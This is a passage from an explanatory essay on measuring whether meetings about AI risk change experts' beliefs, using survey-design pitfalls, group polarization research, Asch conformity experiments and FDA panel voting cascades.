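LEAP's surveys give an idea of how much. In summer 2025, LEAP asked panelists how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The writer Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. LEAP repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who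 responded both times.

The average level experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of the 264 people raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one level, so roughly 70 people made large changes that mostly cancelled out. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

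LEAP's experts moved up 0.2 levels over the nine months while only answering surveys. If a debate project had seen the same rise over that period, its organisers might have credited the debates. LEAP's panelists are not quite an untreated comparison group, since they forecast AI developments every month and may follow the news more closely as a result. Members of the public on the panel, who answered the same question, moved by only 0.07 levels.

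Organisers can estimate a meeting's effect by comparing participants with a control group of similar people who answer both surveys on the same dates but don't attend. If the participants' answers rise by 0.5 levels and the control group's by 0.2, the best estimate of the meeting's effect is 0.3. Organisers should choose the control group at random rather than use experts who turned down an invitation, who may be busier, more sceptical or less interested in changing their minds than those who accepted.

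A wait-list makes a randomised control group easier to arrange. The organisers accept enough people for two sessions, draw lots for who attends the first, and survey everyone before and after it. The second group serves as the control and then has its own meeting, so everyone accepted can attend. The main weakness is that AI safety is a small field. If participants in the first session share its arguments with wait-listed colleagues, the control group's beliefs will change too, and the meeting will appear to have had less effect than it did.

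### Regression to the mean

People's answers vary even when their beliefs don't. Someone who is vaguely worried about AI might put the risk at 30% on Monday and 40% on Tuesday. An unusually high or low answer is often partly due to chance, so the same person's next answer is likely to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose participants' average estimate is 50%, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.8 when nothing has happened in between. An organiser picks the most sceptical participants, who average 10%, or 40 points below the mean. If the overall average and spread of answers stay the same, the sceptics' expected average the second time is 50 − 0.8 × 40, or 18%. The organiser could report that the sceptics nearly doubled their estimates, even if the meeting had no effect.

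Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the Harvard result. The audience started close to the middle of the scale, so regression should have raised low answers and lowered high ones by similar amounts. Instead, 29 people moved up and six moved down. Kestin and Soares also found that people's first answers didn't significantly predict who shifted, although a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 89.

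Regression to the mean is a greater problem for meetings that recruit people because of their extreme views, such as projects that bring together the most and least worried experts. Both groups' answers would be expected to drift towards the middle even without a meeting, and the organisers could mistake this for real convergence. A control group recruited in the same way should drift just as far, so subtracting its change from the participants' change removes the problem. Organisers can also survey people once to recruit them and again just before the meeting, and use only the second survey as the baseline.

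### When has one person changed her mind?

Random variation also makes it hard to count how many people changed their minds. A third of the matched Harvard participants moved up, but some of them may have been wavering between two ranges all along. Clinical psychologists face the same difficulty when they try to tell whether a particular patient has improved, and Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a reliable change index to deal with it. The index divides a person's change by the amount that scores typically vary through measurement error alone:

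standard error of change = SD × √2 × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of the first set of answers, and r is their reliability, which equals 1 if people answer with no random error. The formula includes √2 because both sets of answers contain error. According to the *Reliable change criterion calculator*, the 1984 version of the formula omitted the √2, and other researchers corrected this two years later. The index counts a person's change as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error, because random error alone would produce a change that large in only about 5% of people.

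Take a meeting where the first answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.9. The standard error of change is 25 × 1.414 × 0.316, or about 11.2 points. A participant who moves from 30% to 60% has an index of 30/11.2, or 2.7, so her change is reliable. Another who moves from 30% to 50% has an index of 1.8, so hers could well be noise. The threshold depends heavily on the reliability:

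| Reliability | Standard error of change | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.9 points | 15.5 points |
| 0.90 | 11.2 points | 21.9 points |
| 0.80 | 15.8 points | 31.0 points |
| 0.70 | 19.4 points | 38.0 points |

Organisers can estimate the reliability by asking a control group the same question twice, a few days apart, and calculating the correlation between the answers. If the control group's average also rises, they should first subtract that rise from each participant's change. Clinicians have a similar problem when patients do better on a test because they have taken it before. *Reliable change and the reliable change index* lists how to handle these practice effects among the questions researchers have debated.

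Among 89 people whose beliefs stayed the same, four or five would pass the index's threshold by chance, about half in each direction, so organisers should compare the number who pass with that baseline. A participant who doesn't pass may still have changed her mind slightly. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 5% wouldn't pass at any reliability in the table, even though she now considers a catastrophe 50 times as likely. For small probabilities, it is better to calculate the index in log-odds.

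Ranges such as those in the Harvard poll make the index hard to use, because a participant who moves from the 40–60% range to the next one could have changed their estimate by one point or by nearly 40.

### The effect of having been asked before

The first survey can affect answers to the second. A participant who remembers writing 10% may stay near 10% to seem consistent. McDonald and Hanmer (2023) call this effect an opinion anchor in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. The first survey could also have the opposite effect by alerting her to the topic, so that she listens more carefully.

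To test whether asking people a question beforehand changes the results, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies in which they randomly varied whether people answered both before and after seeing some information, or only after. Asking twice generally gave the same results as asking once. It also gave much more precise estimates, because researchers could compare each person's second answer with their first.

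Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then ran a much larger test, with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. In one of their six experiments, they told some people that foreign aid is about 1% of the US federal budget. In one panel, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people answered only afterwards, but by 0.065 when they had also answered beforehand. Across all the experiments and panels, asking beforehand reduced the measured effect by 20% on average (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 28.5%).

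Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, because doing so typically halved the statistical uncertainty. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the distortion and may have increased it very slightly.

Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their views had changed since the first question. Among those who had given a different answer, half reported no change and 11% reported a change in the wrong direction. Many people had evidently forgotten their first answers, so they would have struggled to be deliberately consistent. The distortion was concentrated among people who described their own change correctly, which fits the idea that remembering an answer makes people stick to it. However, the researchers warn that this comparison may be misleading, because the information itself affected who described their change correctly.

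These results suggest that the first Harvard survey more likely reduced the measured shift than created it. But experts who have defended an estimate in public for years will remember it, so the distortion could be well over 20% at a meeting on AI risk.

Organisers can measure their meeting's effect with a Solomon four-group design. They randomly assign people to four groups, which differ in whether they answer the first survey and whether they attend the meeting. The table gives an invented example.

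| Group | First survey | Meeting | Mean estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 56% |
| B | Yes | No | 50% |
| C | No | Yes | 60% |
| D | No | No | 50% |

Among people who answered the first survey, the meeting raised estimates by six points (A minus B). Among those who didn't, it raised them by ten (C minus D). Answering the first survey therefore reduced the meeting's effect by four points. The survey had no effect without the meeting, since groups B and D, which didn't attend, ended with the same estimates.

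Few expert meetings have enough people to fill four groups, and a study of a small meeting could easily miss a distortion that matters. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) took data from 453 people who had each answered two versions of a question, and simulated a distortion by lowering one group's second answers by 0.2 on a three-point scale. The standard test for such distortions didn't detect it. Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers argue on other grounds that the distortion is small, and then calculate how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

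### Telling the organisers what they want to hear

A demand effect occurs when people guess what the organisers hope to find and adjust their answers to match. Participants at Harvard could easily have guessed, because the speaker had co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the same questions appeared before and after the talk, and the organisers told participants that they would compare the answers. The speaker was also one of the two researchers who analysed the survey.

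The most reassuring evidence comes from online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. Telling randomly selected participants what the researchers expected to find made no detectable difference to the results. Offering some participants money to answer as expected changed the results in a few cases but had no detectable effect on average.

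Mummolo and Peterson may have got their findings because online participants don't read carefully enough to notice the hypothesis. Sood's *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) makes roughly this objection. If Sood is right, the findings offer little reassurance about people who make the effort to attend a meeting on AI risk, since they are probably paying closer attention.

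Mummolo and Peterson's explanation also limits how far their results apply to meetings. They write that demand effects in laboratory studies come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give when they meet participants in person. Online surveys involve no such contact, and participants usually see only one version of the material, so they would struggle to tell what is being compared. At a meeting, participants spend hours with the organisers and answer the same questions twice.

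A wider range of studies gives less reassuring results. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. The effect varied widely, and a new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it, perhaps because some people dislike being told what to think.

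If the Harvard answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a scale from 0% to 100%, an average demand effect of 0.21 standard deviations would be about six points, or roughly the whole mean shift. The comparison is crude because nobody at Harvard handed out a written hypothesis, but demand effects could be large enough to matter.

Economists tend to worry less about experimenter demand effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. But in many economics experiments, participants lose money if they choose what they think the researcher wants over what they prefer, whereas people at a meeting on AI risk lose nothing by reporting a higher probability of extinction.

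*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes an attempt to manipulate the results of four classic experiments by pushing participants as hard as possible towards a chosen answer. The pressure never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but in larger online samples it sometimes produced an effect where none existed. Demand effects are therefore most worrying when an organiser wants to report a small shift.

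Liu and Zhang's recommended approach to distortions from repeated questions is also useful here. Suppose 13 of the 29 people who moved up at Harvard did so only to go along with the speaker, and would otherwise have given the same answer twice. That leaves 16 who moved up and six who moved down. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5.2% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold. So the evidence of real persuasion would no longer be statistically significant if about one in seven of the 89 participants moved up only to be polite. Nobody knows how many did, but one in seven seems plausible.

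Organisers can test how much their apparent wishes affect participants' answers. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately pushed some participants towards a high answer and others towards a low one. If ordinary hints are weaker than these open requests, participants' honest answer should lie between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. At a meeting, half of the closing questionnaires could include the line "We expect people to give higher estimates after this discussion" and the other half could say "lower". If the two halves gave nearly the same answers, the organisers' wishes probably had little effect on them. This comparison wouldn't remove the influence of a persuasive speaker participants had just met, because it would affect both halves.

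A delayed follow-up deals with that influence more directly. Participants answer again a month or more later, at home, in a survey run by someone with no stake in the result. People who raised their estimates to be polite have little reason to repeat them. If the shift persists, that is good evidence of persuasion. If it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because people also forget arguments that persuaded them. The delay also gives outside events time to affect the answers, so the control group has to complete the follow-up too. If that group is wait-listed, its own meeting has to come after the follow-up.

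### Who is missing

Attrition, the loss of participants between the first and last measurements, can shift the average if people's reactions to the meeting affect whether they stay. Of the 129 people who answered the first Harvard survey, 40 didn't answer the second. If sceptics found the talk irritating and left early, the remaining audience would seem easier to persuade than the original audience was.

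Kestin and Soares avoided the worst form of this problem by analysing only people who had answered both times. If they had compared all 129 first answers with all 113 second answers, the average could have risen simply because people with low estimates had dropped out. But the matched answers can't be used to determine how the missing 40 people would have changed. If none of them had moved, the mean shift across all 129 people would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. For the shift to vanish, they would have had to fall by an average of 14 points. To balance the 29 people who moved up, 23 of the missing 40 would have had to move down and the rest stay put. That is possible but would take a remarkably hostile group of early leavers, so attrition is a less convincing explanation for the Harvard result than demand effects.

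An organiser can check whether attrition may have biased the result by comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. If the dropouts started out much lower, bias is a concern. Similar starting points are only mildly reassuring, because two people who both began at 30% may have reacted to the talk in opposite ways. The organiser can also ask a few dropouts for their second answers and their reasons for leaving. At Harvard, 24 people answered only the second survey. If their estimates were similar to those of the 89 who answered both, it would be less likely that either the first survey or the loss of participants had distorted the result much.

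Preventing attrition is usually easier than correcting for it. Organisers can put the second survey on the programme and collect it before anyone leaves the room. Keeping the first survey short also helps, since a long one may put people off answering the second. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision from surveying people twice assumes that doing so doesn't reduce the number who take part.

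Self-selection is a different problem because it limits how far a result applies beyond the people who attended, even if their beliefs really changed. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

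A wait-list doesn't correct for self-selection, because the people on it have also chosen to come. Organisers who want to know how AI researchers in general would react have to draw a random sample of researchers, persuade most of them to attend, and report how many refused. Otherwise, the result applies only to people who would choose to go to such a meeting. That may be enough to decide whether to repeat the event, but not to predict how sceptics who stayed at home would respond to the same arguments.

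## Does discussion make groups more extreme?

People who choose to attend a meeting on AI risk often agree about a good deal before anyone speaks. Social psychologists have found that after discussion, like-minded groups often end up further in the direction they already leaned, which they call group polarization. If everyone at a table already thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely, they may leave thinking it is even more likely. "Polarization" usually means two camps moving apart, but here a single group can polarize while its members increasingly agree with each other.

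### From risky shifts to group polarization

In 1961, James Stoner asked people how much risk they would accept in life decisions, such as choosing between a safe research project and a riskier one with a bigger payoff. After discussing the decisions in groups, they accepted more risk than before. According to *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization* (Turner, 2021), psychologists named this the risky shift and at first thought it happened only with questions about risk.

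Other groups became more cautious, however. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* describes experiments in which American groups started out risk-seeking and became more so, while Taiwanese groups started out risk-averse and shifted further towards caution. A group's median position before discussion was the best predictor of which way it would move.

Moscovici and Zavalloni extended the finding to politics in 1969. They asked students at Parisian secondary schools to rate statements about President Charles de Gaulle and American foreign policy from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). After discussion, the average rating on the de Gaulle statements rose from about 0.9 to 1.2, only a twentieth of the length of the scale. Hundreds of experiments followed, on subjects from punishments to hostility towards outsiders. But the psychologist Roger Brown, who used the experiment as a class exercise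 for years, warned students that it didn't work with every group and that "the effect is not large".

### Sharing an uneven pool of arguments

One explanation, persuasive arguments theory, is that members of a like-minded group know different arguments for the same side. Suppose there are seven arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and three that it won't, and none of them overlap. Each of the first seven doubles the odds of a catastrophe, and each of the other three halves them. Three people start from even odds and adjust for the arguments they know.

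| Member | Arguments for | Arguments against | Odds before | Probability before | Probability after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 94% |
| Ben | 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| Chloe | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 94% |

After pooling their arguments, all three people have seven for and three against. The odds are 2⁷/2³, or 16 to 1, so each person's probability has risen to 94%, up from an average of 79%. The same shift could have happened if they had passed around their arguments on unsigned cards, without learning each other's opinions or caring what the others thought of them.

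For this effect to occur, the pool of arguments has to lean one way and the members have to know different parts of it. If all three members had known all ten arguments beforehand, none of them would have changed their views. The theory therefore predicts smaller shifts among people who know a subject well, which is at least consistent with the Harvard audience, where newcomers changed their views most. It also implies that organisers could weaken the effect by handing out every argument they can find before the first survey.

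### Keeping up with the group

Social comparison theory explains how the same shift can happen even if nobody hears a new argument. Suppose a group admires people who take AI risk seriously. One participant privately leans towards 30%, and is comfortable with that because she assumes she is more worried than most of her colleagues. Then she hears estimates of 40% and 50%. She now thinks 30% makes her look complacent, so she raises it. If others do the same, the average rises.

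If this theory is right, hearing other people's positions should be enough to cause a shift. Turner mentions blackjack experiments in which players took more risk just from seeing other players' bets. That supports the theory, although the players might also have treated those bets as information.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a more direct test, in which researchers put 455 students into groups split about evenly between two sides of an issue. They reasoned that comparison should push the two sides further apart, because each would try to live up to its own ideal. Sharing arguments should instead bring them together, because each would hear reasons it had been missing. The two sides moved much closer together. The usual group polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison.

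This favours arguments as the explanation, but the dispute continued. According to *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, the critics Sanders and Baron claimed that social comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make shifting easier. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes occur and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

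Expressing a view may also make it more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. An AI researcher who repeatedly makes the same case at a workshop could leave more confident in it without having heard anything new.

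Like-minded groups don't always shift, although both main theories seem to predict that they will. In *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017), Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on American football games. A bet on the favourite paid out only if the team won by more than the margin bookmakers had predicted. Groups that backed the favourite tended to settle on larger bets than their members' starting average. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) reports little or no such shift in groups that backed the underdog.

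Gabbay and colleagues suggest that the members were betting dollars but arguing about chances. In their model, the best bet depends on p, the chance of winning it, and α, the person's dislike of risk:

bet = (2p − 1) / (8αp(1 − p))

With an illustrative α of 0.067, people who want to bet $2, $5 and $8 put their chances of winning at about 63%, 75% and 82%. The $5 bettor is halfway between the others in dollars but closer to the $8 bettor in estimated chances, so those two find it easier to agree. If they settle on $6.50 and the third gives in, the group ends up above its $5 average, even though nobody needed a new argument or wanted to look bold. With underdogs, people tended to argue about who would win the game rather than by how much, which left the three members more evenly spaced. A similar shift could happen at a meeting on AI policy, since people who want a five-year pause and people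 who want a permanent ban may have nearly the same view of the danger.

### The Colorado experiment

The best-known test with ordinary citizens took place in Colorado. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Before and after the discussions, each person privately rated their agreement with a policy on each topic from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 10 (agree very strongly).

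The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the cities' opinions moved further apart. Opinions within each city's groups became more alike.

In a later account, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the researchers stress that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme. So people were not just trying to impress their neighbours, although some may have been reluctant to contradict on paper what they had just said aloud. Outside events are also an unlikely cause, because opinion in the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions. But every discussion was among like-minded people, so the experiment can't show how the same people's opinions would have changed in mixed groups.

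### Experiments with mixed groups

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, made that comparison in a preregistered experiment in England. They assigned Labour and Conservative supporters, effectively at random, to discuss a government plan on asylum either with supporters of their own party or with a balanced mix of both. The 724 people who attended watched a five-minute video, and most then talked for 30 minutes on Zoom in one of 86 groups of six to eight. The facilitators asked everyone for a brief opinion, then intervened as little as possible.

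Before the discussions, Conservatives averaged 7.8 out of 10 in support of the plan and Labour supporters 2.2. Afterwards, the gap between the parties was well over one point wider among people who had talked in single-party groups than among those in mixed groups. That is a large effect for half an hour with strangers on a subject where most people had already taken sides. Some of the difference could come from mixed groups moving towards the middle, so the single-party groups may have moved outwards by less than a full point. The experiment shows that a group's composition affects the views its members end up with, which organisers need to know when they assign people to groups.

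The rules of discussion also affect whether groups polarize. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Finnish researchers sorted people by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Participants who favoured restrictions became more tolerant even in like-minded groups. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* compared free discussion with discussion under deliberative rules and found that like-minded groups polarized only in free discussion. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) likewise reports that discussion rules with a moderator counteract polarization in like-minded groups.

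Discussion can also moderate a group's decisions without changing what its members choose on their own. In the experiment reported in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion moved groups towards a fair split, whether or not they were like-minded, but the effect disappeared once people decided alone again.

The wider literature is divided, which is unsurprising given how much depends on a group's composition and rules. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers on deliberation, about half of which reported an increase in polarization and half a decrease. Many of those papers studied mixed groups, including moderated forums of randomly chosen citizens, where there is less reason to expect an increase.

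### Can the answer scale create the shift?

Turner argues that many of the classic results could be illusions caused by scales with too few options. Suppose three people's true strength of agreement is 6, 8 and 13, but the scale stops at 10. They answer 6, 8 and 10, an average of 8. After discussion, all three settle on their true average, 9. The recorded average has risen from 8 to 9, so the group looks more extreme, but its members only converged. The scale recorded the moderate members' full move up but only 1 point of the extreme member's 4-point move down.

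To see how often this could happen, Turner took ten influential studies and searched for pairs of bell curves, one for opinions before discussion and one for after, with the same average but different spreads. If forcing both curves onto the study's scale reproduced the published averages, Turner called the result "plausibly false". The de Gaulle result is one example, because the students' average answer would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 if their true opinions averaged 1.2 both times and the standard deviation fell from 2.5 to 1.09. Turner's study-by-study figures add up to 57 plausibly false results out of 64 (89%), including five of the six from Colorado, though the total stated in the dissertation is 55 out of 60.

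This is a serious criticism, but it shows only that convergence could have produced the published averages, not that it did. Turner calls the figure a worst case and expects well-designed studies to find real polarization in some settings. The explanation could be tested against the original answers, but Turner couldn't obtain them. In the de Gaulle example, it requires about 30% of the students to have chosen +3 before the discussion and another 7% to have chosen −3. The criticism also doesn't apply to every experiment, because some didn't use agreement ratings. The football groups bet money, and Turner says the model doesn't apply to the blackjack studies.

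On a scale from 1 to 10, a person who starts at 9 can rise by only one point but fall by eight, even if their true opinion lies within the scale. Epstein (2025) warns that statements such as "respondents became more convinced" therefore depend on where people started. A control group helps, but may not fully solve the problem. Goyal and colleagues found that answers became less spread out even among people who took two surveys without any discussion, so a control group would show how much of the apparent shift comes from answering twice. But if discussion narrows the spread further, a control group would not account for the apparent shift caused by that extra narrowing.

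Organisers who ask for probabilities avoid the coarse scale but face a similar problem. Suppose three sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which averages 3.7%. If they converge on the average of their log-odds, they all end up at about 1%. The group has become far more sceptical if we average the percentages, but its average log-odds haven't changed, and its median is still about 1%.

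### Good reasons and misleading headcounts

Groups can polarize even when their members reason well. Ana, Ben and Chloe heard relevant arguments and gave each one its proper weight. Gronlund, Herne and Strandberg agree that polarization isn't always a failure of deliberation, and note that people with little power may find it easier to work out what they need among others like themselves.

If three experts separately reach odds of 16 to 1 from the same ten arguments, the correct combined odds are still 16 to 1. The odds would be the same with thirty experts who had shared those arguments. An official who counted each expert's answer as separate evidence might mistakenly multiply the odds and get 4,096 to 1.

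The pool of arguments also depends on who is invited. Suppose there are six more arguments against a catastrophe, known only to people the organiser didn't invite. The full count is then seven for and nine against, which gives odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Each participant reasoned soundly from what she heard, but she is now much further from the 20% that all the evidence supports.

A careful participant could correct for this. If she knows that everyone invited is worried about AI, she should expect to hear mostly worrying arguments and give them less weight. Under Bayes' rule, she can't expect a meeting to raise her estimate on average, because she should already have made any increase she could predict. When like-minded groups repeatedly become more extreme, many of their members probably aren't making this correction. In Colorado, liberals and conservatives moved in opposite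 directions on the same issues, so where those issues depended on facts, at least one side was probably moving away from the truth.

### Meetings that recruit from one side

Many meetings on AI risk draw participants from one side of the debate, because organisers invite people they know and sceptics see little reason to come. Suppose 30 people from AI safety organisations spend two days together and their average estimate of the risk rises from 40% to 55%. Strong arguments may have changed their minds, but the estimate could also have risen because they heard mostly one side's arguments, wanted to keep up with colleagues, or spent two days repeating a familiar case. The average at a workshop of sceptics might fall from 5% to 2% for the same reasons.

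To detect polarization, an organiser has to record each person's private answers before and after, which table they sat at, and how that table leaned at the start. In this invented example, the overall average would hide everything of interest:

| Table | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| A (worried) | 60% | 70% |
| B (worried) | 55% | 63% |
| C (sceptical) | 10% | 4% |
| D (sceptical) | 15% | 3% |
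| All tables | 35% | 35% |

The average across all tables is the same, but the gap between the worried and sceptical tables has grown from 45 points to 63.

The organiser also needs to decide in advance what counts as more extreme. The neutral point on an agreement scale is usually the middle, but 50% is not a neutral estimate of the chance of human extinction. A group that moves from 20% to 30% gets closer to 50% but further from the typical superforecaster's estimate of 1% in the XPT. The median estimate from a broad sample of the field would be a better reference point.

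People at the same table influence one another, so their answers are not independent. Turner found that polarization researchers often ignored this, which makes results look more certain than they are. If tables have m members, and ρ is the correlation between belief changes among people at the same table, the effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With tables of six and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5, so 30 participants provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

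If the organiser can recruit from both sides, randomly assigning people to like-minded or mixed tables will show how much the mix of views at a table affects changes in belief. If not, participants can list the arguments they know, for and against, before and after the meeting. Large shifts among people whose lists barely changed would suggest that something other than new arguments changed their minds. The organiser could also ask sceptics who declined the invitation to write down their best arguments, then give these to a random half of the tables. If those tables shift much less than the others, the absence of sceptics probably caused a good part of the rise in concern.

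## Do public votes and joint statements show private beliefs?

Most experiments on like-minded groups recorded what people wrote in private. Meetings on AI risk more often end with a show of hands or a signed statement, which record only the positions people state publicly. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how far social pressure can change people's public answers. More recently, economists have examined what happened when the rules for expert committees changed at two American institutions.

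### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. In the experiment, everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and the real participant answered after the others had agreed on a wrong line. Participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Most answers were still correct, but this is a high error rate for such an easy task.

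Asch's result doesn't show whether participants doubted their own eyes or just didn't want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate these explanations by having some of their 101 students answer anonymously, pressing buttons behind partitions. Lights supposedly showed these students what the others had chosen. Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students went along with a wrong majority.

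| What students did first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on a pad and later erased it | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing, and competed as a group for a prize | not tested | 12.47 |

Anonymity reduced the errors by only about a sixth. This could mean most of the students' errors came from informational influence, since three people who agree about a line are normally right. But many students hadn't realised that nobody could identify their answers, so the experiment probably understates the effect of full anonymity.

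Writing an answer down first reduced errors much more. Even the erasable pad, which nobody else would see, cut them by a third, and the unsigned sheet cut them by about three quarters. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with a sheet of paper felt as if others could read it, and so felt bound by what they had written.

Errors more than doubled when Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors. Seven of the 15 students in this condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. The numbers are small, but the result is a concern for anyone running a workshop that has to produce a joint document, because its participants also have a shared task and a reason not to let the group down.

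### From lines to opinions

Asch's finding has held up fairly well. In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) collected 133 line-judgement studies from 17 countries. They found that conformity had declined in the US since the 1950s and tended to be higher in countries where people value the group more than the individual. Franzen and Mader report an average error rate of 25% in the 44 studies that followed Asch's method strictly.

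Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Participants who weren't paid for correct answers followed a wrong majority 33% of the time. Those who received one Swiss franc for each correct answer did so 25% of the time, so a small payment reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after hearing the accomplices. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said they shouldn't. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and note that it is close to the result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between answers given under pressure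 to say yes and answers given under pressure to say no, and nobody answered without pressure. If both pressures were equally strong, each moved answers by about 19 points. Franzen and Mader also didn't ask for private answers afterwards, so some participants may really have changed their minds about trade unions.

These experiments show that people will contradict what they can plainly see, and that the political opinions they state depend on who spoke before them. The experiments are weaker evidence of how often experts conform, because the participants were mostly students among strangers, facing a unanimous majority on questions they had rarely thought about. An AI researcher who has published an estimate is more like a participant who has already written down an answer and signed it, which should make her harder to sway.

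On the other hand, questions about AI risk are much harder than judging lines, and difficulty seems to increase conformity. Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory. Those who began with the memory task also went along with the group more often over the whole experiment, as if giving in once made it easier to do so again. Franzen and Mader describe an eyewitness experiment by Baron and colleagues in which the chance of a $20 reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. People who want to be right but can't tell what is right have good reason to consider what others think. An expert who cares about getting AI risk right may therefore rely on her colleagues' views more than one who doesn't, even if she has no wish to please them.

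### Voting in turn

Researchers can study real experts on advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Committee members, mostly outside doctors and scientists, spend a day discussing whether a new drug or device is safe and effective and then vote. Until 2007, members voted aloud, one after another. When a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the first member the chairman called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, and only then announced and explained their votes.

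The FDA made the change because it worried that early voters were influencing later ones. This can happen even if every voter is honest and sensible. Suppose eleven experts, who at first think safe and unsafe equally likely, have to decide whether a drug is safe. Each has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, which is about the accuracy that *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) estimates for FDA panelists. One expert's evidence therefore changes the odds by a factor of four.

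The first two experts have favourable evidence and vote yes. The third has unfavourable evidence, but she can work out from the first two votes what those experts know. Her odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1 in favour, so she votes yes. The fourth expert realises that the third would have voted yes whatever her evidence, so he learns nothing from her vote and faces the same calculation. Everyone else votes yes too. Economists call this an information cascade.

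The final vote is 11 to 0. An official who treated it as eleven independent judgements would put the odds that the drug is safe at 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million to 1. The correct odds are 16 to 1, because only the first two votes contained any information. Cascades can also start in the wrong direction. If experts vote in turn and break ties by following their own evidence, a majority will vote the wrong way about 5.9% of the time, compared with 1.2% if all eleven vote at once.

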